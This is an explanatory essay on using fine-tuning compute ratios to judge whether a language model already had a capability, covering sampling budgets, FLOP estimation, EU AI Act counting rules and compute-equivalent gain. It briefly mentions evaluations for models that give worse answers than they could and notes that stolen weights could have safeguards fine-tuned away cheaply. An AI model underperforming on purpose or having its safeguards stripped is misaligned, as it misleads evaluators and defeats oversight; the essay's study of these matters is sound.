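# Fine-tuning compute as a test of whether a language model already had a capability

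## The criterion and the argument for it

Developers build a language model in one very large training run and then adjust it with further training that uses far less computation. When a short round of this further training enables the model to do something it had failed at, many researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and that the training only brought it out. Their evidence is often the ratio of the computation used in the further training to the computation used in the original run.

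GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to continue text, is a well-documented case. It followed plain instructions unreliably, and users had to write prompts carefully to get what they wanted. OpenAI produced InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations of the wanted behaviour and human rankings of its outputs. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that human evaluators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the extra training used about 0.31% of the original training compute. OpenAI concluded that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because training with less than 2% of the original compute and data has only a limited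 ability to teach a model anything new.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, the developer starts with untrained weights and runs the model over an enormous and varied collection of text. After each batch, the developer adjusts the weights slightly to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning is any later training that changes the weights, whether the model learns to imitate demonstrations or is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards its better answers. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) distinguishes the two by their starting point, describing pretraining as turning data into a model and fine-tuning as turning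 one model into another, usually with data from a narrower domain. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning being judged, so for InstructGPT it is GPT-3.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations that training a model takes. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute for large runs is often given in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a million billion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A blog post on the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2023), gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3's pretraining and 60 for the reinforcement learning that produced InstructGPT. The preliminary stage, on demonstrations alone, took between 4 and 5. The compute ratio is then 60 / 3,640, or 1.6%, and nearly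 1.8% with the demonstrations included. That is consistent with OpenAI's "less than 2%", but it is more than five times the estimate by Davidson and colleagues. Both figures are small, but a gap this large matters for any verdict that depends on whether a ratio is above or below 1%.

### What the base model could reach

Fine-tuning reveals a capability (other writers say "elicits") when it makes reliable or visible something the base model could already reach. If the base model could not reach the capability and fine-tuning supplied it, the capability was created (or "taught"). The distinction therefore depends on how "reach" is defined.

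A model that fails a task before fine-tuning may still have the capability, because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a latent skill and an absent one can produce identical scores. Giving a correct answer some probability above zero doesn't show that a model has the capability either, since language models do this for a vast range of token sequences, including correct proofs they would practically never produce. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore draws the boundary using "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce under finite budgets. Fine-tuning elicits capabilities when it makes behaviours inside this set more likely, and creates them when it changes the set.

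A working test is whether the base model produces the behaviour when given a specified prompt and number of attempts. For a set of problems, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

The result depends heavily on k. Suppose the base model has a 0.5% chance of solving a given problem on each attempt, and fine-tuning raises this to 60%. The chance that the base model succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.995^k, which is about 5% for ten attempts, 39% for a hundred and 99% for a thousand. A judge who allows ten attempts will probably say that fine-tuning created the capability, while one who allows a thousand will say that fine-tuning revealed it, even though they agree on every fact about the model. A verdict is therefore incomplete without a sampling budget. Li and Liu accept this. On their account, what is accessible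 depends on the base model, how one samples from it, the signal that marks an answer as correct, and the compute budget.

With a large budget of attempts, a model can succeed by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has about a 94% chance of getting the right answer at least once in ten attempts, so a high pass@10 on such questions is not evidence of a skill.

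Li and Liu also count optimisation among the budgets, so some training can fall within "reach". But if a short fine-tuning run counts as reaching a behaviour, then every behaviour produced with little fine-tuning compute is a revealed capability by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The compute criterion can be tested only if "reach" means sampling from the unmodified base model.

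### The argument in three steps

Written out, the reasoning behind the criterion is short.

1. Acquiring a skill from nothing takes a large amount of training compute.
2. This fine-tuning used a small amount.
3. So the skill was mostly there already.

Checking the claim about this fine-tuning run only requires adding up the compute it used, though that can be awkward. The premise that needs testing is the general claim about how much compute it takes to learn a skill.

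The argument has some support. Davidson and colleagues note that research on scaling has found a strong relationship between training compute and models' general capabilities, and if general ability takes a lot of compute, it seems natural that a tiny amount more would add little of it. But this evidence concerns broad performance across many tasks. Pretraining teaches a model grammar, French, arithmetic, chemistry and much else at once, and the scaling results don't imply that any one of these takes as much as 1% of the total compute. A small share of a huge run can also be a lot of training. By the blog post's arithmetic, the 60 petaflop/s-days used for InstructGPT would take 192 days on one A100, a top-of-the-line AI chip at the time.

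Another difficulty is that "from nothing" literally describes a network with untrained weights. The premise is plausible for such a network, but a base model has already been pretrained. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) compared models that learned to write Python from untrained weights with models first pretrained on ordinary text. When the Python dataset was small, the pretrained models needed less compute to finish learning, not counting the pretraining itself. Their head start may have come from some knowledge of Python, from much more general knowledge of how text is structured, or from weights that were a better starting point for learning. Low fine-tuning compute therefore shows that the model did not start from zero, but not that it already had the skill.

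The argument therefore needs a stronger premise than the one usually given, namely that adding any skill the base model cannot reach takes a lot of compute even after pretraining. The conclusion follows from that premise, but whether the premise is true is an empirical question that can't be settled just by pointing to how much compute pretraining takes.

Li and Liu give a reason to doubt the criterion. Fine-tuning on demonstrations only trains a model to imitate them, but the demonstrations can come from any source, such as human experts, a long computer search or a stronger model. If they carry information that the base model lacked, the training may teach it behaviour that it would not have produced on its own. Two runs on the same number of tokens use the same compute, whether or not the information in those tokens is new to the model. Donoway and colleagues want to separate elicitation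 from teaching, so they instead measure how many bits of predictive information a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data.

### Where the reasoning and the 1% figure come from

An early version of the argument used the amount of fine-tuning data instead of compute. *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, a post by Barnes from around 2021, repeats a definition that Barnes and colleagues had written for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. They wanted to identify cases where a model gives worse answers than it could, so they had to define what a model "could" do. Under their definition, a model could do a task if someone can get it to perform the task by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, or by some other technique that harnesses latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities".

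This convention was reasonable for its original purpose. As evidence about where a capability came from, it is close to circular, because its definition of "capable" assumes the conclusion of the three-step argument, and only someone who already knows which capabilities are new can apply its final qualification. It also doesn't quantify "much smaller".

The "less than 2%" in OpenAI's post of January 2022, quoted above, is the earliest explicit share of compute known in this line of reasoning, though older examples may exist. The figure of 1% was in use by September 2023, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be. A model belonged to the third level, ASL-3, if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously.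 Either condition could be met immediately or with post-training techniques "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost", which included prompting, tools and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps) as well as fine-tuning. Anthropic included this allowance because someone who stole the weights could almost certainly fine-tune the safeguards away within that 1%. It wanted the level to reflect the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities" whether or not the model would refuse to use them.

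Three months later, Davidson and colleagues reported that the fine-tuning behind the enhancements they surveyed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Their 1% described what developers had been spending, whereas Anthropic's was an allowance for what an attacker might spend. Neither figure came from an experiment that located the point at which fine-tuning starts creating capabilities rather than revealing existing ones, so neither establishes that this point is at 1%. Anthropic's 2023 text is also no longer current policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced it, and version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026.

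Meanwhile, the reasoning spread through research on training methods, where the number of examples often stood in for compute. *LIMA* (2023) described a 65-billion-parameter model that performed strongly after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites that result as a parallel to its own finding on reasoning, and concludes that a small fine-tuning set teaches the model to format an ability it already has. It also claims that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied, which is true by definition if eliciting means drawing out what is already there. Its stronger claim, that pretraining sets the true ceiling on performance, would require that post-training can never create a capability, and the success of a small dataset cannot establish that.

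*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) uses the same kind of inference to test whether an old skill survives fine-tuning. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on a new task and then trains it again on data like the original pretraining data. If the old skill comes back within a few steps, the paper concludes that the fine-tuning had not meaningfully altered it. This inference is safer than the one about InstructGPT because the model had the skill before the fine-tuning, so the only open question is whether the skill survived.

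### Three questions for one ratio

People use the compute ratio to judge where a capability came from, who should be responsible for the modified model, or how little compute someone else would need to obtain the same capability. A ratio that is useful for one of these questions can be misleading for another.

Whether fine-tuning created a capability, who is legally responsible for it, and how easily others can obtain it are separate questions. In an invented example, a small company downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on worked solutions written by a much stronger model, using 0.1% of the pretraining compute. The base model could not produce such solutions in a thousand attempts, but the fine-tuned model produces them routinely, even for new problems. By the sampling test with a limit of a thousand attempts, fine-tuning created the capability. A law that assigns responsibility by compute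 share may still give the company no new duties, because 0.1% is far below any likely threshold (EU guidance sets it at one third). Anyone who can get the solutions can add the capability with little compute.

Assigning responsibility is partly a matter of choice. A legislator can pick a fraction of compute because companies can calculate it and courts can check it, without holding any view about where skills come from. But even a small fraction can matter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compares three families of fine-tuned models (Bloomz, Flan and Minerva) with their base models and finds that fine-tuning can significantly affect capabilities, particularly in narrow tasks. In every case the fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute, so a rule based on total compute would barely reflect the change.

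When the question is how easily people can obtain a capability, it hardly matters whether the model already had it or fine-tuning added it. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) describes people with modest resources "amplifying or appending" capabilities, and the danger is much the same either way. Donoway and colleagues do expect the two to differ in difficulty, since a latent capability may need only minimal data and compute to bring out, while teaching a new one requires more information, in a more predictable amount. However, needing more information does not necessarily mean needing more compute. The absolute cost of fine-tuning is also more informative here than its ratio to the cost of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. One percent of that is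 $500,000, and 0.01% is $5,000. Some of the fine-tuning in their survey used less than 0.01% of the training compute. Neither dollar figure includes human labour, which they did not estimate.

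## Counting the compute on both sides of the ratio

Developers seldom publish the FLOP count of a training run, so a judge usually has to work it out from other figures. The standard estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token counts every time the model sees it. One worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concerns a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

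The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter and per token. Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying numbers that represent the text by the weights and adding up the results. In the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which determines how to change the weights to improve the predictions, takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each weight, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Together they add 4 FLOP, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with about 2 for running the model.

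The formula leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. In a standard model, including it would raise the count by a fraction of roughly L / (12 × d), where L is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. At a width of 5,120, attention adds about 3% for a text of 2,000 tokens but about doubles the count for one of 60,000. The omission therefore matters for reinforcement learning on long written reasoning. The Commission's footnote on when the formula is safe compares the length of the text with the number of parameters instead of the width, and practically every model passes that test.

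A second estimate comes from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. It is often the least certain of the four numbers. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

### Mixture-of-experts models and adapters

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. N should then be the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters for the model, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, while using total parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

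The hardware estimate shows that the higher figure is impossible. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on Nvidia H800s, which have a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Even at full utilisation, that comes to only 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figure implies a plausible utilisation of 35%. (DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak, but the higher figure exceeds even that limit.) *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formula and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A judge who assumed 50% utilisation would get 4.7 × 10^24, or 44% more than the token estimate, so the cross-check is better at catching large errors than small ones.

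A model's total parameter count can be many times its active count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, a factor of 33. Estimating compute from total instead of active parameters overstates it by that factor. The error cancels in the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute if both figures use total parameters. But if the fine-tuning figure comes from chip-hours and the pretraining figure from total parameters, the ratio for V4-Pro comes out about 33 times too small.

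N also cancels when ordinary fine-tuning updates the whole model, so the ratio is fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens. Davidson and colleagues used this shortcut for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to use a web browser. They estimate that fine-tuning used 10 to 25 million tokens, compared with 300 billion in pretraining. The ratio is therefore between 0.003% and 0.008%, which they round to 0.01%.

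Adapters need a different count. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, often less than 1% of the total. N in the formula is still the size of the whole model, because every token has to pass forward through all of it and the error has to travel back through it. The only large saving comes from not calculating how to change the frozen weights, which reduces the compute by about a third, from about 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 4. If an adapter has 0.1% as many weights as the model, using the adapter's size as N would understate the compute by a factor of almost 700. LoRA's main benefit is that it needs much less memory, which lets people with few chips fine-tune models.

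### Orca, counted both ways

Orca is a model with 13 billion parameters that Microsoft researchers made in 2023 by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on step-by-step explanations that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had written, about 5 million from the former and 1 million from the latter, and went through each set four times. That makes 24 million passes over an example. If an example averages 1,000 tokens, D is 24 billion, and the compute is

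6 × (13 × 10^9) × (24 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

For the hardware estimate, the training took about 200 hours on 20 A100 chips. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation,

20 × (200 × 3,600) × (312 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

The token and chip-hour estimates of fine-tuning compute differ by about a fifth, which is good agreement given that the first relies on a guess about example length and the second on a guess about utilisation. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, which comes to 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning therefore used 2.4% as much compute as pretraining by the token estimate and 2.9% by the chip-hour estimate, close to the figure of about 2.5% in the survey by Davidson and colleagues.

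These figures leave out the compute used to run the two teacher models. A teacher uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token in the question and in its explanation. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either teacher. If both had 175 billion active parameters, like GPT-3, producing 6 million examples of 1,000 tokens each would have taken 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about as much as the fine-tuning, and including it would raise the ratio to about 5%.

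The teachers' own training is a much larger omission. Davidson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting even one teacher of that size would raise Orca's ratio to around 400%. A teacher serves many other users, so it would be unreasonable to attribute all of its training to one student. But the explanations were useful because of that training, and the 2.5% ratio leaves it out. Orca illustrates the problem Li and Liu raised about demonstrations from a stronger model.

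### What to put in the numerator

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it learns from, known as rollouts. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, for a total of at least 8. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each answer to limit how far the trained version drifts from it, which adds 2 more. Counting only the weight updates misses at least a quarter of the compute, and much more if the developer discards most of the rollouts.

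Counting the sampling can move a run across the 1% line. *JustRL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and reports a budget of about 140 billion tokens. The Commission's worked examples include a language model of almost the same size, pretrained on 18 trillion tokens with 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. JustRL's budget is 0.8% of that compute if one counts only updates and just over 1% if one adds the sampling. Both figures are probably too high, because the budget matches what the run would use if every answer reached the maximum of 16,000 tokens. *JustRL* estimates that a rival method that sampled 512 answers per problem, instead of 8, needed 4.9 times as much compute.

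Leaving out a training stage can distort the compute count more than leaving out the sampling. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to carry out research tasks, reports 3 chip-hours of training on demonstrations, 750 chip-hours of reinforcement learning and $180 paid to use other companies' models. Someone who took "fine-tuning" to mean only the training on demonstrations would count less than half a percent of the chip-hours. The $180 is about a tenth of the total budget of roughly $1,700, and it paid for computation on other companies' chips that can't easily be converted into FLOP.

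Reward models, which score the answers during reinforcement learning, also need training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training WebGPT's reward model took about 0.01% of the pretraining compute, as much as the training on demonstrations.

Whether to count failed runs depends on the purpose of the comparison. An abandoned run leaves nothing in the final weights, so it has little bearing on whether the base model already had the skill. It matters a great deal when estimating how much compute someone would need to get the same result without being told the recipe. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that its published compute total for the model leaves out earlier research and test runs.

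Successive fine-tunes are easier to overlook. Suppose three groups in turn fine-tune an open model, each using 0.5% of the pretraining compute, and the third group's model can do something the original could not. Each group can truthfully report 0.5%, but producing the final model from the original took 1.5%. The numerator should include all the training between the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that the judge tests as the base and the model that has the capability.

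A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change the result. A developer pretrains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It then trains the model on another 500 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code. Finally, it has the model write 40 billion tokens of solutions and trains it once on the best 10 billion, after abandoning two earlier attempts of the same size.

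| What the numerator includes | FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in the final run | 4.8 × 10^20 | 0.07% |
| The above, plus sampling all 40 billion tokens | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.16% |
| The above, plus the two abandoned attempts | 3.4 × 10^21 | 0.47% |
| The above, plus the 500 billion tokens of mathematics and code | 2.7 × 10^22 | 3.8% |

The largest ratio is more than 50 times the smallest, and there is no arithmetical mistake in any row.

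### What to put in the denominator

The 500 billion tokens in the last row are an example of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the developer uses more selective data or longer texts. Adding mid-training to the numerator can greatly increase the ratio, while adding it to the denominator has little effect because pretraining is so much larger.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training alone is 0.19% of pretraining. Counting the length extension with post-training raises the figure to 4.7%, about 25 times as much. Where to count mid-training, such as this extension, should depend on which checkpoint the judge samples from. If that checkpoint has already been through mid-training, mid-training belongs in the denominator.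 If the claim is that ordinary pretraining on text had already supplied the skill, the judge has to test the checkpoint from before mid-training, and mid-training belongs in the numerator.

Small models often inherit abilities from larger ones, so their own training compute is often a poor measure of what went into them. Suppose a developer prunes a model from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion by removing some of its weights, then repairs the damage by training on 100 billion tokens. The repair takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, while the original training took 7.2 × 10^23. A later fine-tune of 10^20 FLOP is 4% of the repair compute and 0.014% of the original training compute. The original training compute is the better denominator here because that training produced the surviving weights.

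It is less clear how to count compute for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, because no weights pass between them. JustRL started from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason. Neither the small model's pretraining compute nor JustRL's own budget includes the compute that produced R1.

Many developers of commercial models don't disclose pretraining compute, the denominator of the ratio. If a judge knows that a model has 70 billion parameters but only that it was trained on between 2 and 15 trillion tokens, the pretraining compute lies between 8.4 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Any ratio calculated from it has the same 7.5-fold uncertainty, so it is better to report the range than its midpoint.

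### The EU's counting rules

The European Commission has had to settle many of these questions, because some duties under the EU's AI Act depend on the amount of training compute. Its guidelines set out the interpretation it will use to enforce the Act, though they do not bind developers. For most general-purpose models, they define training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced ones, they define it as the cumulative amount used to train the model, generally including all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

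The cumulative count includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. This covers discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. When a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, it also has to count the compute used to train them.

Several things may be left out:

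- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed data experiments that contributed only lessons to the developers
- training the parent models used in distillation
- training reward models and other auxiliary models
- repeating calculations to save memory

Under the cumulative definition, the compute used to write Orca-style explanations would count if the dataset were private but could be left out if it were public, although the student would learn the same things either way. How the definition treats distillation affects the total even more. DeepSeek made V4 by training more than ten specialist models, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then training a single student to match their outputs. The specialists are parent models, so the compute used to train them need not count. If DeepSeek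 had averaged the specialists' weights instead, all of that compute would count.

The guidelines also don't clearly resolve some cases. When DeepSeek trains V4 on tasks that are hard to check automatically, V4 acts as its own reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge answers as well as write them. The guidelines exempt the training of a reward model, even when it is the same model that is being evaluated, but they also require developers to count any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Both rules seem to apply to training V4 to judge answers.

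The Commission lets developers choose their own method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, within 30% of the reported figure, and it expects them to document their assumptions. A ratio of two such estimates is less certain than either one. If the numerator could be 30% higher and the denominator 30% lower, or the reverse, a reported ratio of 1% could mean a true ratio anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.9%. This range also assumes agreement about what to count, and the invented run shows that differences in what is counted can matter far more.

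### How large post-training has become

The habit of ignoring fine-tuning compute formed when it was usually tiny compared with pretraining compute. This was the case for InstructGPT and for most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023, though one, which fine-tuned a large model on carefully cleaned scientific text, used about 10% as much compute as pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, the figure was 0.19%, based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported.

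A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining budget. If that percentage refers to V3's pretraining, the post-training budget was at least 266,000 chip-hours, over 50 times what V3's post-training used. Much of the growth came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and programming, used them to write training data for the final model, and then gave that model thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning. The 10% figure is a lower bound on the budget and is not itemised, so readers cannot tell how much of the compute went into the specialists and how much into the released model.

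It also excludes a stage that many people would call fine-tuning. Before post-training, DeepSeek continued pretraining on about 944 billion tokens, equal to 6.4% of the tokens in V3's original pretraining, to adapt the model to a form of attention that uses less compute.

DeepSeek presented the larger budget as a correction, arguing that developers of open models had invested too little in post-training and that this limited their models' performance on hard tasks. This suggests DeepSeek believed closed developers were spending more, but it is not a measurement of their budgets. V4's post-training is more elaborate still, with ten or more specialists, and post-training's share of the final model's compute would depend heavily on whether the specialists' training is counted.

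The argument from a small ratio does not apply to a model like V3.2, because its ratio is not small. Someone else could still make the argument after fine-tuning such a model briefly and reporting a ratio of 0.01%. But their base model has already been through large-scale reinforcement learning, so a skill that the short run brings out may have come from that stage and not from pretraining on text.

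## Measuring a gain as equivalent pretraining compute

The compute ratio measures only how much compute a round of fine-tuning used. Weighing that compute against the benefit also requires measuring how much the model improved. Benchmark scores don't give a common unit, because ten more points on a mathematics test may take far more progress than ten more on a general-knowledge quiz. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed converting such gains into pretraining compute. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement. They applied it to post-training enhancements, which include tools and prompting as well as fine-tuning.

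The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure the performance p of a model pretrained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model pretrained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the pretraining compute a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide to get CEG = C′ / C.

Ideally, the developer trains every model compute-optimally, choosing the model size and the amount of text so that no run with less compute would reach the same score. The extra compute in step 3 goes to more pretraining on the same general mixture of text, not on text about the task. The CEG therefore compares an improvement that is often narrow with one that is usually broad. Davidson and colleagues point out that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the pretraining.

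### Two ways to estimate the gain

Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced each enhancement rather than running their own experiments. Those papers rarely include an unenhanced model that scores exactly p*, so the team estimated C′ in one of two ways.

Most of the reported compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) are lower bounds. If a small model with the enhancement outperforms a larger one without it, the CEG is at least the ratio of their pretraining compute. In one experiment from 2022, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the puzzles with correct solutions. After fine-tuning, the smallest model (125 million parameters) outperformed the largest model (2.7 billion) without fine-tuning. Both had the same pretraining data, so the compute ratio equals the size ratio, and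 the CEG is at least about 22.

A bound of this kind can't exceed the range of model sizes that the researchers tested. Many of the survey's figures are ratios between the sizes of available models. A CEG "above 26" is the 175 billion parameters of the largest GPT-3 divided by the 6.7 billion of a smaller one, and "above 67" is the parameter count of Google's largest PaLM divided by that of the smallest. An enhancement with a CEG "above 67" is therefore not necessarily better than one with a CEG "above 26".

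The other method fits a line through the scores of unenhanced models, assuming that each multiplication of compute by a given factor adds the same number of points. If multiplying compute by R adds Δ points, and the enhancement adds δ points, then

CEG = R^(δ/Δ)

One of the surveyed enhancements improved a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to math problems. OpenAI raised the score by 8 points by training the verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step instead of on whether the final answer was right. A model with about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 20 points higher than the baseline, so the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

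Because Δ is in the denominator of an exponent, the CEG is very sensitive to how much the baseline improves with scale. If the same 200-fold increase had added 40 points, the 8-point improvement would have a CEG of about 3. If it had added only 5 points, the CEG would be about 4,800. Anyone who reports a fitted CEG should therefore also report how many points extra pretraining adds.

### Toolformer, and other figures from the survey

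In 2023, researchers at Meta fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. They called the result Toolformer. The fine-tuning took 2,000 steps, each on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 262 million tokens. The compute is

6 × (6 × 10^9) × (262 × 10^6) ≈ 9.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

GPT-J's pretraining took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the compute ratio is 0.06%. Davidson and colleagues round the fine-tuning compute to 10^19 and the ratio to 0.1%.

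Toolformer outperformed the largest GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3's pretraining took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 21 times as much as GPT-J's, so the CEG on those tasks is above 20. On question answering, Toolformer outperformed the 66-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT, whose pretraining took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the CEG is above 7. On translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it could use a translation tool. The CEG of the same fine-tuning run therefore ranges from 1 to more than 20, depending on the task.

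The comparison also departs from the definition, because the baseline should be a larger GPT-J, and GPT-3 and OPT come from other model families. Some of the apparent gain may therefore reflect differences in data or architecture. Davidson and colleagues note this problem for Toolformer and for Orca, whose CEG they estimate at about 10.

The table gives their figures for Toolformer and several other enhancements. The last column shows how much each enhancement multiplies the compute used to answer a question.

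| Enhancement | Compute ratio | CEG | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 0.06% | above 20 on some tasks, 1 on translation | 1× |
| WebGPT, fine-tuned to use a web browser | about 0.01% | above 13 on question answering | 1× |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions to a mathematics problem | about 0.05% | above 26 | 200× |
| Verifier trained on each reasoning step | about 0.001% | about 8, compared with an ordinary verifier | 1× |
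| Fine-tuning on self-written programming puzzles | about 0.04% | above 22 | 1× |
| InstructGPT | about 0.31% | above 3,900 on rater preference, above 130 on three benchmarks, 1 on many others | 1× |

These entries don't all use the same kind of baseline. The WebGPT figure compares a model fine-tuned on the full set of human demonstrations with models fine-tuned on an eighth as many, so it measures the gain from more fine-tuning data. When OpenAI also let WebGPT generate several answers and choose the best, a 760-million-parameter version improved on a truthfulness test by more than the gap between it and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which gives a CEG above 220.

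The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of two bounds. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase did. Multiplying the two assumes that fine-tuning on demonstrations would still help as much as a 30-fold increase in size in a model 130 times larger, which nobody had tested. Davidson and colleagues also call the metric overly optimistic because the raters judged the same quality that the reinforcement learning had optimised. The bound of 130 is more direct, since the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three benchmarks.

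All these figures are for GPT-3 and other models of the early 2020s, most of which had received little training beyond predicting text. Developers now commonly train models to reason step by step and use tools before releasing them, so the same enhancements would be measured against a different baseline today.

### Does a large gain at a small cost show that a capability was latent?

Matching GPT-3 by pretraining GPT-J for longer would have taken roughly 3 × 10^23 additional FLOP, about 20 times GPT-J's original pretraining compute. Toolformer, a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, did better than GPT-3 on some tasks after about 30,000 times less additional compute, which is less than a thousandth of the original pretraining. Davidson and colleagues use compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to compare enhancements, and they don't conclude that GPT-J already had the skills. Their figures make that conclusion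 look compelling, though, because it seems implausible that any training could teach new skills so much more efficiently than pretraining does.

For Toolformer, part of the explanation is that much of the improvement came from outside the model. When Toolformer uses the calculator to answer an arithmetic question, the calculator does the arithmetic, so fine-tuning only had to teach GPT-J when to use it and what to enter. The benchmark score measures the model and its tools together, but the CEG expresses the gain as extra pretraining of the model alone.

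Two tests would help separate these contributions. One is to run the fine-tuned model with its tools switched off, since any improvement that remains must be in the weights. The other is to give the base model the same tools and a prompt that explains how to use them. If it can use them, even unreliably, fine-tuning revealed a skill it already had, but GPT-J's own ability at arithmetic may not have changed.

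The verifier's gain, a CEG above 26, comes instead from choosing among 100 solutions that the generating model has already produced. Whenever the system succeeds, at least one of those solutions was correct, which is good evidence that the generating model could reach the answer within 100 attempts. This evidence comes from the sampling, so it would be just as strong if the CEG were 2.

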